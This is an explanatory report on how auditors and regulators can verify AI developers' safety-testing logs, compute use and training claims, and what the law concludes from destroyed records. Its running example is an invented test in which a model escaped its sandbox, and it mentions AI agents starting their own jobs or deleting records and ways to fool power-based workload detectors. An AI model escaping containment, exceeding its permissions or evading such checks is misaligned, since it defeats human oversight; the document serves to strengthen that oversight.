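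Apple, which is suing OpenAI over the alleged theft of trade secrets, claimed in a court filing of 31 August 2026 that OpenAI was destroying evidence. Apple's lawyers said a laptop used by Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI, showed that he had sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence and that she had agreed to follow them. The company did not immediately respond to that claim, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026). OpenAI has said more generally that it followed normal recruiting standards, and that Liu was only trying to help a former Apple colleague when he accessed Apple's files.

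If Apple is right, suspending deletion on OpenAI's servers would not have been enough, because the evidence was also on employees' own devices. An order to preserve evidence has to cover those devices too, and investigators may need to copy the data on them before their owners know about the inquiry.

### A preservation order for a safety test

Test plan 16, the invented sandbox test from earlier sections, can show how an order might work at a frontier developer. Suppose a regulator asks in September 2026 why the team excluded run 17, in which the model escaped.

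| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September, 10:00 | The regulator's letter arrives. |
| 10:20 | The legal department issues an order to keep everything about model 4.2 since 1 April. |
| 10:25 | A program suspends deletion on four of the five systems known to hold such records. |
| 11:30 | The escrow agent confirms that it has a copy of the test log and all the transcripts. |
| 12:00 | The legal department tells the staff. Fourteen people have to reply individually. |
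| 15:10 | The supplier of the fifth system, which stores staff messages, suspends deletion. It reports that 311 messages expired after 10:20. |
| 15 September, 09:40 | A tester replies that an AI agent is due to clear out old sandbox files on 20 September. The legal department cancels the job. |
| 21 September, 09:00 | The auditor looks for 40 dummy files that would normally have expired during the week. One is missing, and the auditor traces it to a sixth system that nobody had listed. |

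The company should immediately report that the 311 messages were lost and explain why. An explanation is easier to check while the supplier still has its own records of the deletion. Riza told the Committee about his files eight months after he approved the shredding.

The auditor's dummy files test whether deletion has really stopped. The auditor spreads them across the company's storage in advance, with expiry dates just after a possible order. If a share *p* of the storage is still deleting files on schedule, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly placed dummy files disappears is

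1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 40 dummy files, the auditor has about a 99% chance of noticing if a tenth of the storage is still deleting files, but only a 33% chance if a hundredth is. Raising the second figure to 95% would take 299 files. Dummy files are easy to create, but they have to look like ordinary records, or someone could preserve them and delete the real records.

The agent due to clear out the sandbox files needs different treatment from the staff. The company could tell it about the order, but it might misunderstand the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. Removing the agent's permission to delete files until the order ends would be safer. The company should do the same for any other program that can delete records, including programs its agents have written.

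## Checking a log as an auditor or regulator

Dummy files can show whether a company has stopped deleting records. They cannot show whether the surviving records are the originals, or whether anyone recorded everything that happened. Suppose an auditor comes to the developer in January 2027 to check its safety-testing log for 2026, which includes test plan 16. The auditor should work in this order:

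1. Collect the signed log heads from the witnesses, and only then ask the developer for its own set. A developer that had rewritten the log could supply heads to match.
2. Check the signature on every head. The public key for this should also come from the witnesses, because a developer that replaced the log could supply a new key along with it.
3. Check that each head extends the last, using consistency proofs. The number of entries should never fall, and any late head needs an explanation.
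4. Recompute the hash of every record the developer supplies, such as the transcript of run 17, and compare it with the hash in the log.
5. Look for gaps in the numbering. Every run needs an opening entry and a closing one.
6. Compare the log with sources that the logging team does not control.

Software can do most of the first five steps quickly. Nakrani's library identifies the entry where a mismatch occurs and can list, in order, the evidence behind a conclusion. With a similar tool, an auditor could start from the company's published claim of one escape in 20 runs and work back through the sign-off and the scores to the transcripts.

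The auditor should also check every delivery of documents against its list, which the Senate's Iran–Contra investigators did not routinely do. Even a complete delivery contains only what somebody searched for, so the auditor should write the search terms, or at least see them.

Some developers will have no witnesses in January 2027, since no law expressly requires them. In that case the auditor should take a log head on the first day and keep it. On later visits the auditor can then test everything from that date onwards, but for 2026 the auditor will depend almost entirely on step 6.

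### Records that other people keep

The most useful outside source is often the cluster scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It records when each job started and ended, whether or not anyone considered it a safety test. If the scheduler lists 23 jobs for plan 16 and the log lists 22 runs, the auditor can ask about the extra job. The scheduler is a good check only if the testing team cannot edit its records.

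A cloud company's bill is more independent, because the cloud company has no reason to charge for less computing than its customer used. The bill lists how many chips the customer used and for how long, but not what the chips did. Staff messages can fill in some of that. If a tester wrote on 3 May that the model had "got out again" and the log showed no escape that day, someone would have to explain the message. Outside evaluators can also keep copies of their prompts and the model's answers, so that an auditor can check whether the company's log contains the same sessions.

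Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the people who would know about a large undeclared project: the researchers who worked on it, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the computers. They suggest asking employees whether the company's statements about their work are accurate. Every interview should be the same length, so that the company cannot identify a whistleblower by how long theirs took. Baker and colleagues accept that a company might still keep the group small and loyal enough for everyone to lie. People can also keep a secret just by staying silent, as they did for years with the torn-up presidential finding.

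The auditor also has to check that the released model is the one that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. An evaluator can repeat some of the tests through the public service and compare the results. A stronger check is to have the chip running the model compute the model's hash and sign it, but according to the same report, existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined cheat.

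### A gap of 300,000 chip-hours

An auditor can also test whether the log accounts for all of the company's computing capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could rule out a secret training run. If verified jobs add up to a data centre's full capacity, no capacity was left for one.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips and the auditor examines a period of 30 days. The capacity is

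10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7,200,000 chip-hours.

The logged runs account for 6.9 million chip-hours, which leaves 300,000, or about 4%, unaccounted for. One chip running all month provides 720 chip-hours, so the gap equals about 417 chips running all month.

| Possible explanation | Next question |
|---|---|
| Chips stood idle between jobs | Does the scheduler show the same idle periods, and did power use fall during them? |
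| Chips were broken | Do the repair records give matching dates and serial numbers? |
| Jobs crashed, and the log counts only finished work | Does the scheduler list the crashed jobs, and do they have closing entries in the log? |
| Another team or a customer used the chips | Who paid, and do that group's records show the same hours? |
| The log leaves out start-up time | Does the gap close if the auditor counts the scheduler's hours in the same way? |
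| Testers left runs out of the log | Which jobs loaded the model, and does each have a run number? |
| Someone trained an undeclared model | Were there long, unbroken jobs, and did large new files appear in storage? |
| An intruder or an AI agent started its own jobs | Whose account started them, and what did they connect to? |

The first five explanations are innocent and probably more common than the last three, but a company could use any of the five as a cover story. The auditor should ask for the company's explanation in writing before revealing what the scheduler and power records show.

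The missing 4% of chip-hours would have been enough to train a small language model nine times, though far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained such a small model on 48 chips in 27.8 days, or about 32,000 chip-hours.

But an auditor could not detect a missing safety test from the monthly total. If run 17 used eight chips for two hours, it took 16 chip-hours, or about 0.0002% of the month's capacity. To find a missing test, the auditor has to match each of the scheduler's jobs with an entry in the log.

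Some auditors may prefer to count calculations instead of hours, because limits on AI training are often set in calculations. This creates another innocent source of mismatch, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a company could honestly declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could also cheat if the auditor assumes that its chips work less efficiently than they do, by using the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues consider assuming very high efficiency to prevent this, but an honest company might then be unable to account for all the computing its chips supposedly did. They suggest estimating the best efficiency achievable in practice.

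### Checking the total against power use

Electricity use can show whether the unexplained chips were idle. If each working chip draws about 700 watts, the 417 chips would account for roughly 290 kilowatts of the 7 or so megawatts drawn by all 10,000. Baker and colleagues write that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but that precise readings for each chip could require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers. They also advise inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

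The current a chip draws can reveal whether it is doing undeclared work, as well as whether it is busy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was either standing idle or running a model for users. A program learned what this looked like and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector.

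The method can fail badly if the recordings used to define normal work include training. Kimpson's program set its alarm at a level that 95% of one set of recordings stayed below. If training makes up 5% of that set, the program starts to treat training as normal. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 without any made the program miss every stretch of hidden training that ran alongside declared work. It raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the auditor.

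An auditor could test the detector by running some training openly, much like planting dummy files. The detector in this case would have passed that test because it still recognised training that ran alone. The auditor therefore has to control what runs on the chip during the original recordings.

### How many entries to check

Checking every entry against outside sources would take too long, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a share *p* of the entries disagree with the outside sources, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is the same as for dummy files, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of entries wrong and 300 checks, it is

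1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only 0.1% of log entries are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 has a 26% chance of finding an error. To have a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check about 3,000.

| Share of entries that disagree | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The length of the log hardly matters, so three hundred checks are as good for a billion entries as for a hundred thousand. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell access to language models. It also shows that an auditor needs more checks when the test is unreliable. If a company cheats on 10% of requests but the test detects only one cheated request in a hundred, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, as many as if the company had cheated on 0.1% of requests and the test were perfect.

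An auditor can find false entries by sampling the log, but not missing ones. To find missing entries, the auditor also has to sample jobs from the scheduler, or charges from the cloud bill, and look for each one in the log.

The auditor should draw both only after the witnesses hold a head that covers the whole period, or the company could correct the chosen entries before handing them over. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes basing the draw on the log's final hash combined with a random number that a public service issues later, so neither side can predict or steer the choice.

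If an auditor checks 300 random entries and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong. A log of a million entries could still contain nearly 10,000 errors, including the entry for run 17. Sampling suits routine entries, but the auditor should check every excluded run, release approval and deletion, since there are few of them and each could hide something serious.

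### Proving what produced a model

A developer may record in a training log that run 31 used dataset version 7 and produced model 4.2. An auditor could confirm this by repeating the whole run, but at a frontier developer that would be very expensive. Researchers have spent several years looking for a cheaper method.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name, in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training in each and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computing as real training.

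Other researchers soon found a counterexample to that claim, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, identified further weaknesses. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the problem as unsolved.

Proof of training data instead aims to show what a model learned from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, noticed that a model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. This pattern is missing if a developer invents a saved version of the model or skips part of the declared data. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so it cannot choose a convenient order afterwards.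 These tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

The tests caught several kinds of forgery in experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one, the forger joined two training runs to hide what had happened early in the second. But the memory test cannot find secret data that the auditor does not know to look for. Retraining a suspicious interval revealed even a 5% addition of data from a different source, but the auditor first has to pick the right interval. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including those that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and produces much of its own training data. This is a large omission because frontier developers now rely heavily on it.

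Checking a log is harder because an honest rerun of the computation may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding a second 4. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Chips add thousands of numbers at once in varying orders, so *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that comparing outputs is not enough to tell honest work from cheating. If an auditor allows for small differences, a cheat may be able to build up a larger change over many steps.

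Two projects from late 2026 remove the differences instead. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn forced every calculation into a fixed order while training OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. They published its data and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single computer, even one with a different kind of chip, and should get exactly the same weights. Training cost about five times as much as usual, which few frontier developers would accept for their main models.

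Even then, checking a few steps proves little about the rest. OPEN-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps. If a developer had added undeclared data to one of them, checking 300 random steps would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check some steps and together cover the whole run.

Xia and colleagues settled for repeating steps on the same kind of chip with the same software. That slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. They tested the method on fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. In a run of 100 steps, they planted two false reports and one skipped update, then drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth had a false report that the weights had not changed, and repeating the step showed that they had.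 The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

Checking steps with unusual figures first cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the developer had secretly changed the size of the adjustments. When the developer had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer because the skipped steps looked ordinary. Both comparisons relied on knowing how many false steps there were, which a real auditor would not know. The auditor also needs the weights and the training data, which a frontier developer may refuse to hand over.

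A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that disclosure, because it is a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But proving every step of training this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image model. Its own method proves only that a particular model gets a particular score. The developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights.

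Producing the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking them took less than half a second. These timings are for separate components, not a complete audit. The method could still help with a safety test, because the developer cannot swap in a better-behaved model after seeing the questions, but it cannot show what the developer trained the model on.

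None of these methods has yet worked on a frontier-sized model in the published tests. They also start from a run the developer has declared, so they cannot rule out a second, undeclared one. The chip-hour reconciliation is a better check for undeclared runs.

Repeating a safety test takes less computing than repeating a training run, but the auditor needs a log with the right details. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, which are the starting values for the model's random choices. They also recommend repeating whole batches of inputs, because some models handle an input differently depending on what else is in the batch. With those details, and arithmetic that always rounds the same way, the auditor could run the model from run 12 again and expect the same transcript.

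### What outside auditors have been able to see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in June 2025 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to cheat. An evaluator who accesses a model through the developer's own service usually cannot tell whether the public will get the same model, or whether the developer ran other tests and did not disclose them.

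The investigation of the Hugging Face incident went further, because METR's and Redwood's investigators could study the agents' actions and reasoning on OpenAI's premises. Those conditions allow step 4 for the records supplied. Step 6 requires access to schedulers, bills and staff across the whole period, and the investigators had only six days and a limited range of dates.

The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors have also set January dates for board reviews, as Stan reports. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose an undemanding one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair. One answer is to publish the procedure in advance, including the number of checks and the outside sources, so that others can see what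 the auditor left out.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a government evaluator in the US Commerce Department that works on AI standards and safety, is supposed to be independent. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not mean that anyone has changed a finding, but an auditor should collect a developer's log heads from witnesses outside the government as well as from the centre.

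## What missing records do and do not show

An auditor who completes all six checks may still find a gap. Suppose the log of test plan 16 has an entry for run 17, with the hash of its transcript, but the developer cannot produce the transcript. The hash proves that the file existed. It does not show whether someone deleted the file to hide the model's escape, a program deleted it on schedule, or it still exists and nobody has found it. Several legal rules cover such cases, and they differ mainly in how much someone has to prove about why the record is missing.

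### When destroying a record is a crime

The main US offence for tampering with records is section 1519 of the federal criminal code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Under *Obstruction of Justice*, model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record and intended to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The investigation may be only "contemplated", so a person can commit the offence before any agency has opened one.

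The U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011) also covers making a false entry. A tester who tried to mislead a federal agency by inventing the excuse that run 17's sandbox was "wrongly configured" could therefore face the same charge as one who deleted the transcript. Deleting logs to obstruct a purely state inquiry would fall under state law instead.

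Congress created the offence in July 2002 after the Arthur Andersen scandal, according to the law firm Eisner Gorin LLP. Andersen audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's financial troubles became public in 2001, Andersen told its staff to destroy documents under its retention policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission had not yet subpoenaed Andersen, but some of Andersen's officials knew an investigation was likely.

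A jury convicted Andersen under an older law, which makes it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone else to withhold or alter documents needed in an official proceeding. On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. Rehnquist (2005) wrote for the court that the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what the crime required, so jurors could have convicted Andersen without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains that the prosecution also had to show that the persuaders had a particular official proceeding in mind.

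The court did not decide that Andersen was innocent, and it did not interpret section 1519, which Congress had passed after the shredding. Prosecutors today would probably find the newer law easier to use in a similar case, because it applies even when an investigation is only contemplated, but they would still have to prove intent. A developer that deletes test transcripts after 30 days, with no investigation in mind, does not commit this offence, even if the transcripts would have been useful.

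### When a US court presumes the worst

In a civil case, a court can respond to lost evidence with an adverse inference, a presumption that the evidence would have counted against the party that lost it. For electronic records in US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules sets the conditions. *Amended Rule 37(e)* reproduces the text, which a judge has to apply in stages:

1. The party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit that had begun or that it should have anticipated.
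2. The party lost the information because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.
4. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm.
5. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

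*Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how intent can affect the penalty for deleting records. An employee of One DC, a group that was one of the plaintiffs, had deleted relevant files after the lawsuit began. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss One DC from the case. The judge did not find that the group had meant to deprive them of the files, and ordered it to pay only some of their fees and costs.

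The rule made US law more lenient towards careless deletion. Before December 2015, several appeals courts had accepted that negligence could justify an adverse inference, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The change did not apply to physical evidence, so in some courts a company that carelessly shreds a paper report may face a harsher presumption than one that carelessly deletes the electronic version. The publishers suing OpenAI will probably have to prove intent to get the harshest penalties they have requested.

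Under the rule, the transcript of run 17 is not lost if an escrow agent can supply a copy. The rule also does not apply if the testers never recorded the run, because there was nothing to preserve. Auditors and regulators can set stricter conditions, since the rule binds only courts.

### The nearest rules in England and the EU

English law has long allowed a presumption against someone who withholds evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

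English judges can similarly draw an adverse inference from a witness's absence. In the fraud case *National Bank Trust v Yurov & Ors* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020), the judge said the witness must be someone who might have been expected to have material evidence on a disputed point. For an AI developer, that could be the engineer who configured the sandbox.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more directly relevant to AI because it treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person makes a plausible claim and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The claimant does not have to prove intent. But the duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company might argue that it does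 not apply to a log it has already deleted.

### The Swiss banks' missing accounts

The most thorough test of what to conclude from missing records came from an inquiry Paul Volcker led eight years before his Oil-for-Food one. Many Jews had put money in Swiss banks before or during the Second World War, and survivors and heirs who asked about these accounts after the war often got nothing. Jewish organisations and the Swiss Bankers Association set up Volcker's committee in May 1996 to look for the accounts, according to JTA's *Saga of Swiss Accounts Ends* (1999). That December, a Swiss federal decree banned the destruction of relevant records.

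A few weeks later Christoph Meili, a night guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland (UBS), found two large bins of old papers in the bank's shredding room. *Swiss Bank's Discarded Files Saved by Night Watchman* (Andrews, 1997) describes handwritten ledgers, contracts and lists of mortgaged buildings in German cities under the Nazis. Meili took an armful and gave it to a Jewish organisation in Zurich.

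UBS admitted a "deplorable mistake" after shredding hundreds of pounds of documents from a subsidiary that had done much business with Nazi Germany. The bank's historian had reviewed the documents and judged them irrelevant to the Holocaust debate, but he had kept no inventory. According to Business Standard, UBS also said that it had destroyed no client account records. Both claims may be true, but nobody could check them without an inventory. Meili lost his job, and police investigated him for breaching bank secrecy.

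Volcker's committee published its report in December 1999. Korman (2004), in *In Re Holocaust Victim Assets Litigation*, gives the figures:

| Accounts open in Swiss banks at some time in 1933–45 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some record survives | 4,100,166 | 60% |
| No record survives | 2,757,950 | 40% |
| Total (estimate) | 6,858,116 | 100% |

For many accounts in the first row, the only record was a card with the customer's name. The auditors identified about 54,000 accounts that had probably or possibly belonged to victims of the Nazis. A later review, in which the banks asked for further exclusions, cut the number to 36,000. Nobody can say how many of the 2.8 million accounts without records belonged to victims.

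### Was the destruction systematic?

The committee's summary, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Holocaust Restitution* (1999), says the auditors reported "no evidence of systematic destruction of records of victim accounts". It also describes deceitful conduct by some banks, including withholding information from heirs. JTA's *Swiss Banks May Have Destroyed Documents* adds that the committee found four irregular cases of destruction at one large bank, identifiable as UBS from the mention of Meili, and another at the Banque Cantonale Vaudoise.

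According to an annex to the Volcker Committee's report, however, Swiss law required banks to keep correspondence and accounting records for only ten years, and the banks "regularly and systematically" destroyed older material. One bank made no exception for dormant accounts and kept no list of what it had destroyed.

Edward Korman was the US judge in charge of a $1.25 billion settlement between Holocaust victims and two Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse. He lost patience when the banks' lawyers repeatedly cited the Volcker Committee's finding to show that the banks had never systematically destroyed documents. Korman wrote that the banks had destroyed another year's records every year, although they knew that victims' families were asking for them, and that "if this is not 'systematic,' it is hard to know what is."

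Korman and the committee largely agreed about what the banks did. The committee found no evidence that the banks had destroyed records in order to hide their past behaviour. Korman thought the banks had financial reasons to do so, but that their motives did not matter to a family that could no longer prove its claim. He also gave the auditors' historical conclusions less weight than those of a separate Swiss commission of historians. His order does not prove intent, because it is an angry reply to the banks' objections and the case had settled without a trial. But the committee's failure to find such evidence is only weak support for the banks, because auditors have little to find when a bank keeps no list of the papers it destroyed.

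The banks could also influence when the ten-year retention period began. They charged fees on small dormant accounts until nothing was left, closed them, and could destroy the records ten years later. In the 1980s UBS issued written instructions for emptying accounts in this way. If the retention period for an AI developer's logs began when it withdrew a model, the developer could similarly start that period sooner by withdrawing the model early.

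### How the tribunal paid claims without records

Korman's court had to divide the settlement among claimants whose evidence the banks had often destroyed. A tribunal in Zurich decided the bank account claims under the court's supervision. *Special Masters' Final Report on the Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement Distribution Process* (Gribetz and Reig, 2019) explains how the tribunal used presumptions to decide them.

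If a record showed that a victim had owned an account but not who had received the money, the tribunal presumed in many circumstances that neither the owner nor the heirs had. If the record did not show the balance, the tribunal used an average for that type of account. If no record survived, a claimant who described a relative's deposit plausibly and in detail could receive a flat $7,250. The tribunal made 12,301 of these payments.

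Evidence could overturn a presumption, and the tribunal rejected claims to 512 accounts because documents showed that the bank had closed them properly and paid the owner. It also sent 89,858 letters to claimants who had named a relative for whom it found no matching account.

The averages proved too low. According to Korman's 2010 order in the same case, *In Re Holocaust Victim Assets Litigation*, Helen Junz, a senior official at the tribunal, recommended raising the presumed value of a custody account, which holds securities, from 13,000 to 31,000 Swiss francs, and of a safe deposit box from 1,240 to 5,300. The auditors had originally left out a large group of closed accounts that tended to be worth more because they doubted that these had belonged to victims, but the claims process showed that they had. By then the tribunal had used presumed values for 4,057 of the 4,616 accounts it had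 awarded. Paying the full increase would have cost about $230 million and exceeded the limit for bank account claims, so Korman approved $100 million.

An auditor who has to assume a value for a missing test result faces the same choice of comparison group. The average of the surviving results will be too favourable if the company tended to lose the bad ones.

The tribunal's presumptions were also easier to justify than similar presumptions against a developer would be. The banks had already agreed to pay a fixed sum, so the presumptions affected who received the money, not how much the banks owed. A presumption that triggers a new penalty needs stronger evidence.

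### Records that existed after all

Some of the records that families believed lost were in Credit Suisse's files. In 1938 Albert Uffenheimer, who had fled Germany for England, told the bank to send his securities to a German bank. His wife was still in Germany, and the authorities had threatened to punish him. In May 1949 his widow's representative asked Credit Suisse about the account. It replied that secrecy law prevented it from answering and that it had to keep correspondence for only ten years.

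An internal memo from the same month, which Korman quotes, shows that the bank still had the correspondence and knew that Uffenheimer had acted under duress. The legal department therefore advised withholding the information and, if necessary, citing the ten-year rule. In 1954 the big banks' lawyers agreed to give the same answer for any transaction more than ten years old, even where they had the records.

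*Testimony of Neil M. Barofsky* (Barofsky, 2026), given to the US Senate, describes a similar case from a more recent investigation, involving Leo Volk, an SS officer with a wartime account at Credit Suisse. In the late 1990s the bank's researchers found a document confirming the account, but in 2001 the bank told the Swiss historians' commission that no such account existed. Other records were merely hard to find. An earlier report by the Independent Ombudsperson, the post Barofsky holds, noted that a central archive contained an unknown number of client records that nobody had scanned or indexed individually.

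An auditor should not accept "we no longer have it" as proof of deletion. If a program deleted the transcript of run 17 on schedule, the developer should be able to produce the rule and the log entry for the deletion, and show that other files expired on the same day.

### How much a gap proves

Suppose that 10% of developers are hiding a serious breach, and that unexplained gaps occur in the logs of 40% of those developers and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 developers, 40 of the 100 hiding a breach have a gap, as do 45 of the other 900. The probability that a developer with a gap is hiding a breach is therefore 40/85, or about 47%.

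In general, if *b* is the share of developers hiding a breach, *g* the share of those with a gap and *i* the share of the others with a gap, the probability is

*bg* / (*bg* + (1 − *b*)*i*)

All these numbers are invented, but changing them shows what makes a gap informative.

| Situation | Gap if hiding a breach (*g*) | Gap if not (*i*) | Probability of a breach, given a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40% | 5% | 47% |
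| Before anyone has asked for an explanation | 42% | 25% | 16% |
| Routine deletion also creates gaps at half of all developers | 70% | 52.5% | 13% |
| Reliable logging | 40% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Reliable logging, and developers hide breaches more carefully | 20% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Only 1% of developers are hiding a breach | 40% | 5% | 7% |

When developers routinely delete records, a gap is nearly useless as evidence, because honest developers have almost as many gaps as dishonest ones. A similar problem arose in Switzerland, where there were no records for 40% of all accounts, so a missing file was very weak evidence of whether a particular account had belonged to a victim. In adopting its presumptions, the tribunal was deciding who should bear the consequences when the facts were unknown.

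A complete log is also weak evidence that no breach occurred. Under the starting assumptions, finding no gap lowers the probability of a breach only from 10% to about 7%, because most developers hiding a breach have no gap in their logs either.

Which record is missing also matters. A disk fault that destroyed one of the 22 transcripts from test plan 16 at random would hit run 17 about 5% of the time, whereas someone trying to hide the disputed escape would choose that transcript. The auditor should decide which records are most sensitive before looking for gaps, because almost any missing file can look suspicious afterwards. Two gaps are not necessarily twice as suspicious as one, since the same disk fault may have caused both.

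Reliable logging can also protect an honest company. In 2012 a customer of DBS Bank in Singapore demanded money from an account dating from 1983, but the bank had no trace of the account from February 1984 onwards. According to *Banking Law*, the judge in *Chua Kok Tee David v DBS Bank Ltd* (Coomaraswamy, 2015) accepted that the bank kept such rigorous records that the only explanation was that the account had been closed. A developer with a well-tested log could similarly argue that a run with no entry never took place. The Swiss banks could not have used this argument, because they had destroyed the records of so many real accounts.

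### What to do about a gap

The easiest response is to ask for an explanation. In the table above, explanations cleared most of the innocent developers, which raised the probability for the rest from 16% to 47%. US government agencies already have a similar rule. According to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*, they must notify the head of the National Archives of any actual or threatened unlawful destruction of records, and the Archives tracks each case until it is resolved. Developers could have the same duty to report a lost safety record before an auditor finds the gap.

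If the explanation does not settle the matter, the developer can repeat the test, provided it has kept the model, prompts and settings. Another 20 runs may not be enough, because a test that small can easily miss the threshold by chance. In 100 runs, a model that escapes 10% of the time would usually escape between 4 and 16 times. Repeating the test shows what the model can do, but not what happened in run 17 or who deleted the transcript.

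The auditor can fill that gap without accusing anyone by applying a presumption against the developer. Run 17 then counts as a successful escape, which brings the total to two and triggers the extra safeguards in the test plan. The developer can avoid this by producing the transcript or other good evidence that the sandbox was faulty. The presumption affects only the decision for which the company needed the record.

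A fine has to be large enough to make hiding a result unprofitable. If hiding the second escape saves a company $50 million by avoiding a delay, and the company has a one in four chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $200 million. A company has reason to risk a smaller fine, especially if it expects the record to do it more damage than the fine would.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Main weakness |
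|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Every gap | The company may invent one |
| Repeat test | The model and test settings survive | It cannot recreate a past incident |
| Presumption against the developer | The record would have affected a particular decision | It may be wrong |
| Fine | The developer was careless or acted deliberately | A rich company may prefer to pay |
| Limits on deployment | The missing records concern a serious danger and nobody can repeat the test soon | Users lose a service that may be safe |

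Limits on deployment should end once the developer provides the missing assurance. For example, a regulator could bar model 4.2 from using tools that can run code until the company completes another 100 sandbox runs.

### Punishing gaps without proof of intent

Under strict liability, the regulator would punish a developer for any unexplained gap, whatever caused it. This rule is simple to enforce and gives developers a strong reason to maintain backups. In the example of 1,000 developers, the regulator would punish all 40 that have a gap and are hiding a breach, but also 45 that are hiding nothing, which is more than half of those punished. That is the best objection to strict liability, and it becomes stronger if careful companies record less so that they have less to lose. A regulator can reduce the incentive to record less by listing the records that every developer must create, so that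 a record nobody made also counts as a gap.

Requiring proof of intent avoids punishing those 45 companies. But a regulator that can prove intent in only one case in ten will punish just four of the 40 that are hiding a breach. The evidence of intent may have been in the deleted records. Even when paperwork survives, as Iqbal Riza's written approval of the shredding at the UN did, it can fit carelessness better than a cover-up. A company can also choose a short retention period years before any inquiry, then let its software delete the evidence without anyone making a decision that a prosecutor could question. The Swiss banks' ten-year rule had much the same effect.

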